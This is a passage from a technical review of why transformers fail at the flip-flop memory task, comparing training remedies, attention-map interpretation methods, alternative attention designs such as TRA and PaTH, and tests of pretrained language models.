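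Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 30, and schedules that changed the strength of the penalty during training, steadily or in waves, starting at step 0, 2,000 or 5,000. The best settings cut errors by about a factor of ten. Sharpening and heavy embedding dropout were their most effective remedies on sparse strings, but sharpening didn't bring the errors to zero.

The tenfold figure is probably a little too high. The paper shows the three settings from this search that no other setting beat on both sparse and dense strings, but it chose them using the same test sets that provide the reported error rates. Because error rates vary so much between runs here, the best of many settings owes part of its advantage to luck. New runs with the chosen settings would give a fairer estimate.

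### Combining the remedies

Dropout and sharpening help on sparse strings, and fixed position encodings help on dense ones, so it makes sense to combine them. Liu and colleagues tuned all three jointly to get their best networks among those trained only on ordinary strings, but these networks still had glitch rates above zero.

It was very hard to find a setting that reliably improved on the baseline for both kinds of string. Remedies that reduced errors on one kind usually left errors on the other unchanged or increased them. Apart from training on the rare strings, no remedy eliminated the errors in transformers, while the LSTM needed no remedy. Individual transformers sometimes reached zero errors, but no setting made this dependable.

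For someone who has to use a transformer, varied training data is fairly clearly the best option, and even a small share of rare examples may help a lot. Embedding dropout, a fixed position encoding and sharpening are worth adding when the rare cases are unknown. Training a larger network on the same data seems the least promising option.

### Writing out the state

All these remedies leave the network to find the bit in a single pass. Another approach is to have it write down the stored bit as it goes along, a technique known as chain of thought or a scratchpad. For a flip-flop string this could look as follows, with the written-out states in parentheses:

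`w 0 (0) i 1 (0) i 1 (0) w 1 (1) i 0 (1) r 1`

The network can produce the next state from just the last state and the latest instruction, which are both within a few tokens. A gap of 200 ignore instructions becomes 200 easy steps. The network now works like a recurrent one that uses the text as its memory.

Liu and colleagues didn't test this on flip-flops because they consider the evidence from other tasks sufficient. Some of that evidence comes from their 2022 paper, in which they trained transformers on parity and nested brackets with strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 128. The plain transformers failed on the longer strings, but transformers with a scratchpad and a position encoding that favors recent tokens succeeded. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for each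 state in transformers that write out states, as one would expect if the network had learned the automaton.

Written reasoning takes extra time and memory. A 512-token flip-flop string has 256 instructions, so it needs 256 extra tokens, which the network must generate one after another. This gives up the parallel computation that makes transformers attractive. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) object to relying on written reasoning for this reason. They also argue that a model shouldn't need it for inferences that people make automatically, like deciding whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one.

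Liu and colleagues expect that errors can also survive inside a single step of written reasoning, because the step may itself require flip-flop operations that the model can't break down further. For example, a model working through a long program might note the value of `x` each time it changes. To use `x` later, it has to find the latest of these notes. The earlier ones are outdated writes, and a long chain of thought contains many of them, much like a dense string. If the notes have a rigid format, as in the example above, the latest one is always at the same distance and easy to find, but free-form reasoning lacks this regularity.

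Mozer and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the next guess was 42, it answered "lower" again, although its choice was still in its input. This is a single exchange and doesn't identify attention as the cause, but it shows that a model can fail to use state it has written down.

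Rare cases can also cause errors within a single step. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trains a transformer to run programs in a small language called MicroPy by writing out each step of the execution. A model trained on data with too few long-output steps failed on a program in which one step had to write a combined list of about 52 entries, longer than any it had seen in a single step. The researchers deliberately included long steps in the main model's training data.

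## What the attention patterns of trained models show

Error rates don't explain why a network fails, so Liu and colleagues looked at attention maps. These are grids with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to, and darker cells mark larger weights. The maps are easy to misread, so it helps to narrow the problem down before looking at them.

### From a wrong answer to a cause

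A good start is to plot the errors against the distance to the stored bit, as Liu and colleagues did for one baseline network. Their plot has errors at many distances, but it shows counts rather than rates, and some distances are much more common than others in the test sets. The sparse and dense sets together contain about 318,000 reads with no ignore directly before them and about 34,000 that follow 100 or more ignores. If each group had 50 errors, the error rate would be about nine times as high in the second group.

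They measured distance from the last write or read. Also measuring it from the last write alone would help show whether the network gets the bit from the write or the read. If errors increase with distance from the write even when a read came in between, the network is probably getting the bit from the write.

Stress strings isolate one difficulty, whereas random strings differ in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues used one stress string with a write followed by 800 do-nothing inputs. A harder version had a write, 32 do-nothing inputs, a write of the opposite bit, and 800 more do-nothing inputs, for a total of 834 tokens with a single outdated write.

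The last step is to switch to the bare automaton and inspect the smallest network that can do the task. One layer with one head is enough, so there is only one attention map to read, compared with 48 in a network with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer.

### What a correct pattern looks like

Liu and colleagues compared many of their networks on a string of eight inputs. It has at least two correct attention patterns:

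| Position | Input | Stored bit | Latest write | All writes of the stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | write 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | write 0 | 0 | 6 | 3, 6 |
| 7 | write 1 | 1 | 7 | 1, 7 |
| 8 | nothing | 1 | 7 | 1, 7 |

The "latest write" column shows the pattern they call ideal, because it follows directly from the definition of the task. The last column shows the equally valid "dense" pattern.

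One-layer, one-head networks answered correctly both with and without attention sharpening. The sharpened network put all its attention weight on the latest write, while the other spread its weight much less tidily.

In a network with 6 layers and 8 heads, trained with a penalty that sharpens attention, one head in the first layer matched the ideal pattern. This also happened when the penalty applied only to the first layer, and the later layers still developed sharp attention without it.

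A match on eight tokens is weak evidence that the network relies on that head, because 47 other heads also contribute to the answer. Testing this would require switching the head off and seeing whether the answers change. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes the errors that language models make with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, so a network can contain a correct head and still give a wrong answer.

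### Confident attention to the wrong write

Some sharpened one-layer networks kept attending to a write near the start of the string after later writes had replaced it. Every version of the sharpening penalty produced this error. It was much more common when half of the training inputs were writes than when a tenth were.

Liu and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that attention to early positions gets more training. In a string of 500 inputs, all 500 positions can attend to the first, but only the last can attend to the last. An early write also becomes a valid target again whenever the stored bit returns to the value it wrote, as position 1 does at position 7 in the table.

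Sharpening may also make the mistake hard to undo. If α is the attention weight on a token, its derivative with respect to that token's score is α(1 − α), which is 0.25 when α is one half but about 0.00000001 when α is 10^−8. Once a head has put nearly all its weight on an earlier write, a small increase in the correct write's score hardly changes the output, so the prediction loss provides little gradient to correct the mistake.

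A head that always attended to the first write would be right only about half the time after the second write, so ordinary test strings would reveal the problem immediately. Attention drift is harder to detect because it affects only unusual strings.

### Attention drift

Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head network with a linear position encoding on strings of 500 inputs, about half of them writes. They then gave it the 834-token stress string. At early positions, the head correctly attended to the latest write. Further along, its weight started to move to recent do-nothing tokens, and at the end of the string it attended entirely to those. (A footnote says that the weights off the latest write add up to about 10^−7, which contradicts the text and is probably a slip for the weight left on it.)

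The do-nothing tokens hold no bit, so the head no longer gets the bit that was written. If this happens whichever bit was written, the network gives the same answer whether the 800 do-nothing inputs follow "write 0" or "write 1", and one of those answers must be wrong.

The stress string is longer than the training strings, has two writes instead of about 250, and has a gap far longer than any likely to have occurred in training. The chance that a run of 32 do-nothing inputs starts at any given point in a training string is about 1 in 4 billion. The sparse test strings in the main experiments are no longer than the training strings, so drift can explain errors on them only if the gap, rather than the extra length, causes it. A string of 500 inputs with one write at the start would test whether the gap alone causes drift.

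Liu and colleagues suggest that the position encoding distorts the attention scores, as in their proof that a head can work at every length only if two of its position vectors are orthogonal. However, a head that meets this condition can still drift if its bonus for writes is fixed. Calculating the dot product of the two vectors in the trained network would help distinguish between these explanations.

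With a fixed bonus, the change would also be quite abrupt. If each step back lowers a token's score by b, the write's weight falls from 99 percent to 1 percent over about 9.2/b tokens, or 92 tokens if b is 0.1 and 13 if b is 0.7. Liu and colleagues' maps of the stress strings show only every 32nd position, so a 13-token change could fall between two rows.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a similar breakdown in a transformer trained to copy strings with RoPE. Two heads in its first layer attend to special tokens around the boundary between the input and the output, which helps the network keep its place. On strings longer than those in training, this pattern becomes discontinuous and then breaks. The network can also find its place by matching the surrounding text, but not when parts of the string repeat.

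Drift seen in a network with one head may not occur in bigger ones. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found that some networks with one head per layer learned a sorting method that failed on longer lists. With two heads per layer, every network used the same general type of solution, yet all worked on longer lists. Liu and colleagues' 6-layer networks have eight heads per layer, but their published drift maps cover only the one-head case.

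### Why a large weight can mean little

A network trained without sharpening can put its largest attention weight on the wrong token and still answer correctly. Liu and colleagues show several examples. This can happen because the head multiplies each weight by the corresponding token's value vector, and the wrong token's vector may be tiny.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the size of the product instead:

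contribution size = ‖α f(x)‖,

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the head's value and output matrices. They tested the idea on BERT, a language model from Google. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, which had puzzled earlier researchers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be smallest where its weights are largest, so it adds little to the output. When Liu and colleagues applied the same correction to their flip-flop examples, the correct token came out on top.

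Size still leaves out direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token pushes the output in the direction it finally takes:

c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v),

where v is the token's transformed value vector and o is the output. The contributions of all tokens add up to 1, and a token that pushes the other way gets a negative number.

Here is a made-up example of a flip-flop read. The value is +1 for a written 1, −1 for a written 0 and zero for an ignored token:

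| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution size | Contribution with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest write (1) | 0.3 | +1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Outdated write (0) | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

The output is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive and gives the correct answer, 1. The raw weights suggest that the head attends to an ignored token. The sizes point to the correct write, but only the last column shows that the outdated write cancels two thirds of the signal, so another conflicting write could reverse the answer.

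Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared measures of token importance on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the tokens each measure ranked most or least important and checked how much worse the models' predictions got. Raw attention weights ranked tokens least accurately. Multiplying them by the size of the value vector improved the ranking, and also accounting for direction improved it further.

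An attention weight close to zero is much easier to interpret than a large one, at least in a one-layer, one-head network. There, an earlier token can affect the answer only through its weight times its value vector. With a weight around 10^−8, which Liu and colleagues treat as zero, the value vector would have to be about 100 million times larger than the others to matter. The drift result is therefore strong evidence of a lost bit.

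In a model with more layers, even a zero attention weight on the write is weaker evidence that the model failed to retrieve the stored bit. An early layer might copy the bit onto an ignored token, and the read could then get it from there. The later layer's attention map would show no attention to the write and a lot to a token that seems irrelevant, even though the network found the right answer.

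### Different maps, same answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked how much attention maps reveal about a network's algorithm. ("Myopic" methods look at one component at a time.) They had networks predict the next closing bracket in strings of balanced brackets. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets, so one might expect the network to attend to the last unmatched open bracket.

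The trained networks had two layers with one head each and reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention maps didn't look like a stack. Among 40 networks of each design that differed only in their starting weights, the squared differences between pairs of maps added up to an average of 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps.

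They also proved that a network can solve the task with uniform attention, where every token gets the same weight. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and the vectors for a matching pair sum to zero. After `( [ ]`, the square brackets cancel and only `(` remains in the sum, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Because the attention weights are all equal, the attention map doesn't show how the network solves the task.

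A one-layer network has fewer ways to handle flip-flop strings than bracket strings, because no matching token cancels an outdated write. The attention map of a one-layer flip-flop network is therefore more informative than that of a bracket network. But a network with 48 heads, which is closer to the networks people use, can divide the computation among them in many ways.

Trained models' solutions vary on other tasks too. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), three 12-layer networks learned the same retrieval task. Their solutions were very different apart from the first useful head, and each used four heads when three would have been enough. Most of the remaining heads did nothing useful.

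So an attention map, tidy or not, doesn't prove whether a network has learned the textbook algorithm. Wen and colleagues accept that readable patterns can emerge, and their criticism of interpretability doesn't apply to work that traces a computation through the entire network.

The analysis also led to a training penalty for changing the output when a balanced group of brackets is added to the front of the string. With this penalty, networks trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500. For flip-flop languages, a similar penalty could apply when a network changes its answer because extra ignores were added before a read.

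### Tracing the whole computation

No study since 2024 appears to have traced, component by component, how a trained transformer solves the flip-flop task or why it fails. Opper and colleagues published attention heatmaps of small flip-flop networks to illustrate their threshold method, but heatmaps have the limits described above. The analysis that Liu and colleagues called preliminary in 2023 is still preliminary.

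The closest traced circuit handles half of the problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) examines how a network closes quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, which requires looking up one bit. In an early layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, and copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the quoted text. Nothing overwrites the bit, so the head never has to pick out the latest of several, as it would in a flip-flop language.

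Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied changing state in large pretrained models. Their prompts describe objects being put into boxes, removed or moved, and the model has to say what is in one box. To find the responsible heads, they ran the model on two versions of a prompt, copied individual heads' outputs from one run into the other and measured the effect on the answer. They found that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question is clear, rather than keeping an up-to-date record as they process the text. The models handle a removal by tagging the object so that it becomes a less likely answer for every box. Such a tag would work badly on flip-flop strings, where the same two values keep coming back.

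The same method would suit flip-flops. One could take a string that a network gets wrong, change the latest written bit along with the answers to any reads that depend on it, and run both versions. Copying head outputs from one run to the other would show where the bit gets lost.

One can also study a network's behavior without inspecting its attention or other internals. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds an automaton from a transformer's answers to chosen strings and uses counterexamples to correct it. Some of the transformers in its experiments had perfect sequence accuracy but had learned the wrong language. For a flip-flop network that had learned the task correctly, the method would extract the small automaton that defines the task. If the network forgot its bit after a certain number of ignores, the automaton would need extra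 states to count them, which would reveal the limit.

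## Changing the attention mechanism

A transformer with ordinary attention has to learn to find the latest write, and the rule it learns often fails on rare strings. Several newer designs build part of this search into the attention step. Some count distance only over the relevant tokens, and in one, each new write cancels the older ones.

### Threshold relative attention

Opper and colleagues designed threshold relative attention (TRA) to end the conflict between content and position in the attention score. At position i, a TRA head works like this:

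1. It computes the usual content score S(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k for every token j up to i.
2. It drops every token whose score is zero or negative.
3. It numbers the remaining tokens from right to left, so the nearest has distance 1 and the next has distance 2. Dropped tokens don't count.
4. It computes a decay rate δ, between 0 and 1, from the vector at position i.
5. It gives each remaining token a weight proportional to exp(S(i, j)) · δ^D, where D is the distance from step 3, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

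Take the string `w 1 i 0 i 1 r 1 w 0 i 1 r`, where the next bit must be 0. Suppose that an earlier layer has marked the written bits, that the head gives those bits a content score of 3 and every other token −1, and that δ is 0.1 (these values are made up):

| | Written 1 (position 2) | Written 0 (position 10) | The other 11 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content score | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| After the threshold | 3 | 3 | dropped |
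| Distance | 2 | 1 | none |
| δ^D | 0.01 | 0.1 | none |
| exp(score) · δ^D | 0.20 | 2.01 | none |
| Final weight | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |

The TRA head puts 91 percent of its weight on the correct bit. Ordinary attention with the same content scores and no position signal would give the two written bits about 45 percent each, so it couldn't distinguish them. Adding 200 ignore instructions before the read would not change the TRA weights.

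If all writes have the same content score, the latest one gets at least a share 1 − δ of the weight, however many older writes there are. It therefore outweighs all the others combined if δ is below one half. This removes the trade-off between dense and sparse strings, which in the simplified model required a bonus of about 177 for writes. In Opper and colleagues' published code, normalization keeps every content score at or below 8 for the network size they used, and TRA doesn't need higher scores.

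TRA depends on a threshold that cleanly separates relevant tokens from ignored ones. If a token that should be ignored scores slightly above zero, it counts as an item and pushes every earlier write one step further back. With the numbers in the example, two such tokens after the latest write would cut its weight from 91 percent to about 15 percent. If a relevant token falls below the threshold, it gets no weight, so the prediction loss provides no gradient through that head to raise its score.

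### How it compares with other designs

Opper and colleagues compared TRA with eight alternatives. Three of them also change how attention selects tokens.

**The forgetting transformer** gives every token s a gate f_s between 0 and 1, and multiplies a token's attention weight by the gates of all the tokens that follow it, up to the reading position:

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(S(i, j)) · f_{j+1} · f_{j+2} · … · f_i.

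This amounts to ordinary distance, as Opper and colleagues describe it, only if the gates are about the same for every token. Because the gates depend on the tokens, a network could in principle set them close to 1 at ignored tokens and close to 0 at written bits, so that older writes fade while the latest one stays strong. But the gates at ignored tokens must be very close to 1 to work over long gaps. A gate of 0.95 shrinks the weight of a write 60 tokens back by a factor of about 22, which a higher content score can make up for. For a write 400 tokens back, the factor is about 800 million. Gaps of 60 tokens are already rare in training, so training puts little pressure on the gates to move closer to 1.

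**Contextual position encoding** measures position with a count that depends on content instead of distance in tokens. Each head computes a gate for every token, and a token's position is the sum of the gates between it and the reading position. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on flip-flop strings. In the paper's example, the gates are 1 only at `w` tokens, so the latest `w` is always at position 1, however many ignores follow it. An encoding based on token distance has trouble isolating a write at an unknown, distant position. Unlike TRA, the method leaves irrelevant tokens in the softmax. It uses a fixed set of learned position vectors and interpolates between them when a count isn't a whole number.

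**The differential transformer** computes a second set of attention weights to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. It doesn't change how the model encodes position, and the version in this comparison uses RoPE.

All the networks had four layers with four heads each. The table shows the average share of strings with every answer right, over four seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

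| Design | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15% | 99.97 ± 0.1% |
| Learned position vectors | 27.4 ± 13.1% | 90.6 ± 5.6% |
| Learned bias for each distance | 41.2 ± 47.3% | 70.5 ± 10.9% |
| Randomized position labels | 12.6 ± 15.9% | 86.9 ± 9.9% |
| RoPE | 100% | 72.8 ± 1.3% |
| Differential transformer | 100% | 77.8 ± 6.7% |
| Forgetting transformer | 100% | 93.4 ± 4.2% |
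| Contextual position encoding | 100% | 95.1 ± 4.4% |
| TRA | 100% | 100% |

Every design scored 100 percent on ordinary strings. Five of the nine also scored 100 percent on dense strings, so only the sparse strings distinguish those five. The network without position encoding does better on sparse strings than on dense ones, as one would expect if its attention isn't drawn to late ignored tokens and it has no information about which of many writes came last.

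The differential transformer scored only five points higher than RoPE on sparse strings, which is less than the spread between its seeds. Cancelling attention to irrelevant tokens seems to help little if position can still make the head attend to the wrong place. The forgetting transformer and contextual position encoding, both of which let content affect distance, did much better. If errors are independent, their scores correspond to wrong answers on about 2 and 1.4 percent of sparse reads.

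Opper and colleagues also trained a smaller pair of networks with two layers and one head. TRA again solved the task completely, and no other design did at that size. The forgetting transformer's attention maps show a weaker preference for recent tokens than TRA's, apparently because a stronger preference would have hidden distant writes.

TRA's advantage extends beyond flip-flops to copying strings. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, it correctly copied 98 percent of strings of 200 to 300 symbols, compared with 3.5 percent for the next best design, the forgetting transformer.

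### Finding the first match as well as the last

A network with a fixed bias toward recent items could do well on flip-flops and still be unable to retrieve anything else. Opper and colleagues built a harder test, Flip-Flops++, to check for this. Each example pairs a string, in which a trigger symbol occurs several times, with an instruction to return the symbol just before or just after the first or last trigger. For the string `bcxaklcaztyab` with trigger `a`, the answers are `x` (before the first), `k` (after the first), `y` (before the last) and `b` (after the last).

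The training strings had up to 50 symbols and the test strings had 51 to 500. These are the average scores for four of the designs:

| Instruction | RoPE | Forgetting transformer | Contextual position encoding | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first | 99.3% | 51.7% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Before first | 98.7% | 57.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| After last | 38.1% | 65.0% | 89.5% | 99.8% |
| Before last | 33.9% | 76.4% | 91.3% | 100% |

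The forgetting transformer did well on the original test but much worse on this one. Contextual position encoding and TRA can both find first and last matches, with slightly different strengths. Contextual position encoding was perfect on first matches, and TRA was nearly perfect on last matches. RoPE learned to find the first trigger but not the last, and finding the last is the half of the task that resembles a flip-flop read.

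Unlike the original, Flip-Flops++ requires the network to apply different rules depending on the instruction, so it can't succeed with a fixed preference for recent or early tokens. TRA computes δ separately at each position, so it can reduce its preference for recent tokens by moving δ toward 1.

### Erasing old writes with PaTH

*PaTH Attention* (2025) changes the keys themselves as the sequence goes on. Each token s has a matrix

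H_s = I − β_s w_s w_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, w_s is a vector of length 1, and β_s is a number between 0 and 2. The network computes w_s and β_s from the input. The attention score is then

S(i, j) = k_jᵀ H_{j+1} H_{j+2} … H_i q_i,

so a key passes through the matrix of every later token before it meets the query. RoPE is the special case in which every matrix is the same fixed rotation, whatever the tokens are.

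The matrices can delete information. If β_s is 1, H_s removes the part of a key that points along w_s and leaves the rest alone. The paper uses this to prove that a two-layer PaTH transformer can solve the flip-flop task:

1. In layer one, each bit attends to the instruction just before it. The network can then distinguish a written bit from a bit after `i` or `r`.
2. In layer two, every written bit has the key (1, 0), and every other token has the key (0, 0).
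3. The matrix of a written bit deletes the first entry of every earlier key. The matrices of all other tokens leave that entry unchanged.

In `w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r`, the key of the written 1 starts as (1, 0). The `i 0` leaves it unchanged, but the written 0 changes it to (0, 0). The key of the written 0 also starts as (1, 0), and `i 1` leaves it unchanged. At the read, it is the only key with a score above zero, so the head attends to it and returns 0.

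All the competing scores are exactly zero, so the latest write needs a score of only about 10.8 to get 99 percent of the attention weight in a 512-token string. The two-layer construction for ordinary attention needed a scaling constant of about 2,400.

The theorem holds for any maximum length n. It says that some two-layer network answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 1/n^100 on all inputs up to length n, with numerical precision that grows in proportion to log n. For n = 512, the permitted error is below 10^−270. The construction multiplies the queries by n, so each maximum length has its own network. (Some of the published formulas for layer two use the wrong index and, taken literally, would erase nothing. The accompanying text describes the intended version.)

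In the experiments, one layer with two heads was enough. PaTH computes w_s with a short convolution over three neighboring tokens, which may do part of the first layer's job. The paper reports these error rates for one-layer networks:

| Design | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
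| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

Stick-breaking attention is another recent method that adjusts attention scores according to the tokens between the query and the key. PaTH's error on sparse strings is about one in a million, far lower than that of any other design in the table, but it would still fail a strict worst-case standard.

The other three designs hadn't learned even the ordinary strings, which makes the gap less impressive. A head in a single-layer network has no earlier layer to mark which bits belong to writes. In the comparison by Opper and colleagues, RoPE and the forgetting transformer had four layers and were perfect on ordinary strings. The table is therefore good evidence that PaTH needs less depth, but weaker evidence that it would beat a deeper network on rare strings.

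In a related test, the network reads a long list of variables that are repeatedly assigned new values and must return the N-th most recent value of a given variable. Two-layer PaTH networks could do this for N up to 3 on sequences of 768 tokens, while the forgetting transformer and stick-breaking attention did poorly. So PaTH can learn more than a preference for the newest item.

### Adding recurrence to a transformer

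LSTMs solve the flip-flop task by carrying the bit forward, so adding some recurrence to a transformer is a natural idea. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) compares two ways to do this.

A universal transformer is recurrent in depth. It applies the same layer repeatedly, a learned rule determines when to stop, and every repetition attends to the whole string. The temporal latent bottleneck is recurrent in time. It splits the string into chunks of fixed size, processes each chunk with attention, and passes a small memory to the next chunk, so attention never covers more than one chunk and the memory, however long the string is.

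They trained on 160,000 strings from FFL(0.8) and measured accuracy on the last read of each test string. The scores below are averages over three runs on sparse strings, at the training length and at twice that length:

| Network | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| Universal transformer | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| Universal transformer with added gates | 73.1% | 70.9% |
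| Chunks of fixed size | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| Five chunks of any size | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Recurrence in depth lowered accuracy, and the universal transformer did barely better than guessing. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suspect that it failed to learn when to stop. Recurrence in time raised accuracy by a few points. To test why, they fixed the chunk size instead of the number of chunks (last row). When the number of chunks is fixed, chunks get longer as strings do, and accuracy fell slightly at 1,024 tokens. It didn't fall with a fixed chunk size, which suggests that keeping the attention span constant matters. This is tentative, because the differences between the two rows are small compared with the spread across three runs.

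Neither version came near the LSTM's perfect score, even though Ray Chowdhury and Caragea included sparse and dense strings in the validation set they used during training. A chunked network still uses softmax attention to read its chunk and update its memory, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes within each step.

### Twenty-four designs on a shorter test

The studies so far used different network sizes, training data and scores, but Zuhri and colleagues trained their 24 designs under one setup. They include a RoPE transformer, the forgetting transformer and PaTH, along with Mamba, LSTMs and a family of networks that use the "delta rule".

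The delta rule is close to a flip-flop write. The network keeps a matrix S that stores values under keys, and updates it with

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ.

The term S_{t−1} k_t is the value currently stored under the key. If k_t has length 1 and β_t is 1, the update replaces that value with v_t. PaTH applies the same kind of matrix inside softmax attention. Kimi Delta Attention, from the developers of the Kimi language models, adds gates to the update that let parts of the old memory fade at different rates.

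Flip-flop strings are among the benchmark's formal languages, and Zuhri and colleagues report that most designs in each family learn the languages they can express. That is a much weaker result than a perfect score on sparse and dense strings, because the test uses only short strings like those in training and averages accuracy over reads. The memory can hold many values instead of two, which makes guessing much less useful but doesn't make rare strings more common.

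The two-layer softmax attention networks, including PaTH, scored near zero on two other tasks, tracking a running sum and combining rearrangements of five objects, where a 128-token string counted as correct only if every position was right. LSTMs and a related recurrent design did much better. *PaTH Attention* had reported over 90 percent accuracy on a task with the same rearrangements, using fewer layers than the methods it was compared with. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the setups differ in length, scoring and depth, but PaTH's advantage doesn't seem to carry over easily to a new setup.

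### Is the problem solved?

Opper and colleagues say that TRA is, to their knowledge, the first transformer to solve the flip-flop benchmark fully. Perfect scores on four seeds are weak evidence on their own. TRA's design is a better reason to believe the result, because adding ignored tokens doesn't change the attention weights, provided that the head drops every one of them. Tests on difficult strings built by hand could help show whether trained networks always do this.

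None of these studies compared the two strongest designs, PaTH and TRA, with each other. Opper and colleagues didn't test PaTH, and neither *PaTH Attention* nor Zuhri and colleagues tested TRA.

A design that solves flip-flops could still be worse at ordinary text. To check, Opper and colleagues trained networks of about 100 million weights on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a model as uncertain as it is. Lower is better. With the 128-token window used in training, TRA scored 30.04, RoPE 30.11, contextual position encoding 30.20 and the forgetting transformer 30.30. The differential transformer had the best score, 29.46, despite its errors on sparse flip-flop strings. TRA's scores varied by 0.32 between seeds, which is more than its lead over RoPE, so neither is clearly better on this test.

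The differences grew in tests on windows of up to 4,096 tokens. Most designs got worse quickly. Contextual position encoding held up until about ten times the training length, and TRA and the forgetting transformer kept improving up to 32 times that length, with TRA slightly ahead. But the training windows were only 128 tokens, which is very short for a modern language model, and a model trained on long text might not need these changes. According to a comment in the published code, dropout on the TRA scores is crucial to avoid sudden jumps in the loss when training on text.

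The evidence for PaTH reaches a larger scale. The paper trained models with 760 million weights on 50 billion tokens:

| Design | Wikipedia perplexity | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 19.01 | 40.4% | 52.7% |
| Forgetting transformer | 18.33 | 41.7% | 53.1% |
| PaTH | 18.03 | 44.0% | 54.2% |
| PaTH with forget gates | 17.35 | 44.1% | 54.2% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the wider context. PaTH's 3.6-point lead on it is about the size of the noise from random seeds. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), changing only the seed when training models of 1.3 billion weights moved LAMBADA scores by up to 4 percent and most other benchmarks by 1 to 3 percent. PaTH's perplexity gains may be more reliable, but its results are reported without a spread across seeds.

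The models were trained on windows of 4,096 tokens. On longer text, RoPE failed abruptly, while PaTH stayed stable up to about 32,000 tokens. PaTH alone still scored zero at looking up a phone number in an 8,000-token directory. Adding forget gates raised the score to 66.6 percent, so erasing keys and fading old tokens seem to help with different things.

However, PaTH runs somewhat slower than RoPE, and in a common low-precision number format, rounding can make the repeated multiplication of keys diverge unless the programmer caps β below 2. Replacing RoPE with PaTH in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model with 7 billion weights, raised its score from 18.1 to 21.9 percent on a test of applying theorems, but lowered it from 69.1 to 65.4 percent on competition mathematics and from 82.3 to 77.4 percent on a coding test. The paper suggests that conversion works better before a model has finished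 training. A 1.7-billion-weight model converted at an earlier stage, then trained further on text, code and mathematics, did slightly better than the RoPE version on all three tests of mathematics and code.

In 2025, *PaTH Attention* described RoPE as the standard choice in most leading language models. Neither that paper nor Opper and colleagues report a large production model that uses their design, and the largest model in the TRA experiments has about 100 million weights. For language models that use RoPE, the flip-flop scores for RoPE itself are therefore more relevant than those for the new designs, which aim to remove RoPE's errors on sparse strings.

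## Testing large language models on overwritten values

Pretrained language models learn mostly from ordinary text, so to test them on the flip-flop task, researchers must put the task into words or explain its rules in a prompt. Early tests were small, but later ones require the model to give the latest value of something that has changed dozens or hundreds of times.

### Light switches and rules explained in chat

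In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave pretrained language models a plain-English version of the task, in which Alice's light switch was the memory and Bob's fruit was the distraction. Each prompt began with a random example of length 16 to show the pattern, and the model then had to complete "The light is turned". They tested three sizes of GPT-2, a Pythia model and GPT-NeoX-20B on 500 sequences at each length. Larger models tended to do better, but every model got worse as the sequences grew longer.

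The researchers also explained the rules for `w`, `r` and `i` to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. It could get sequences of up to 400 symbols right. Given 1,000 symbols, it replied that `w` was for "white" and `i` for "ink", and described someone drawing on paper. The model was no longer following the rules, which is a different failure from retrieving the wrong bit.

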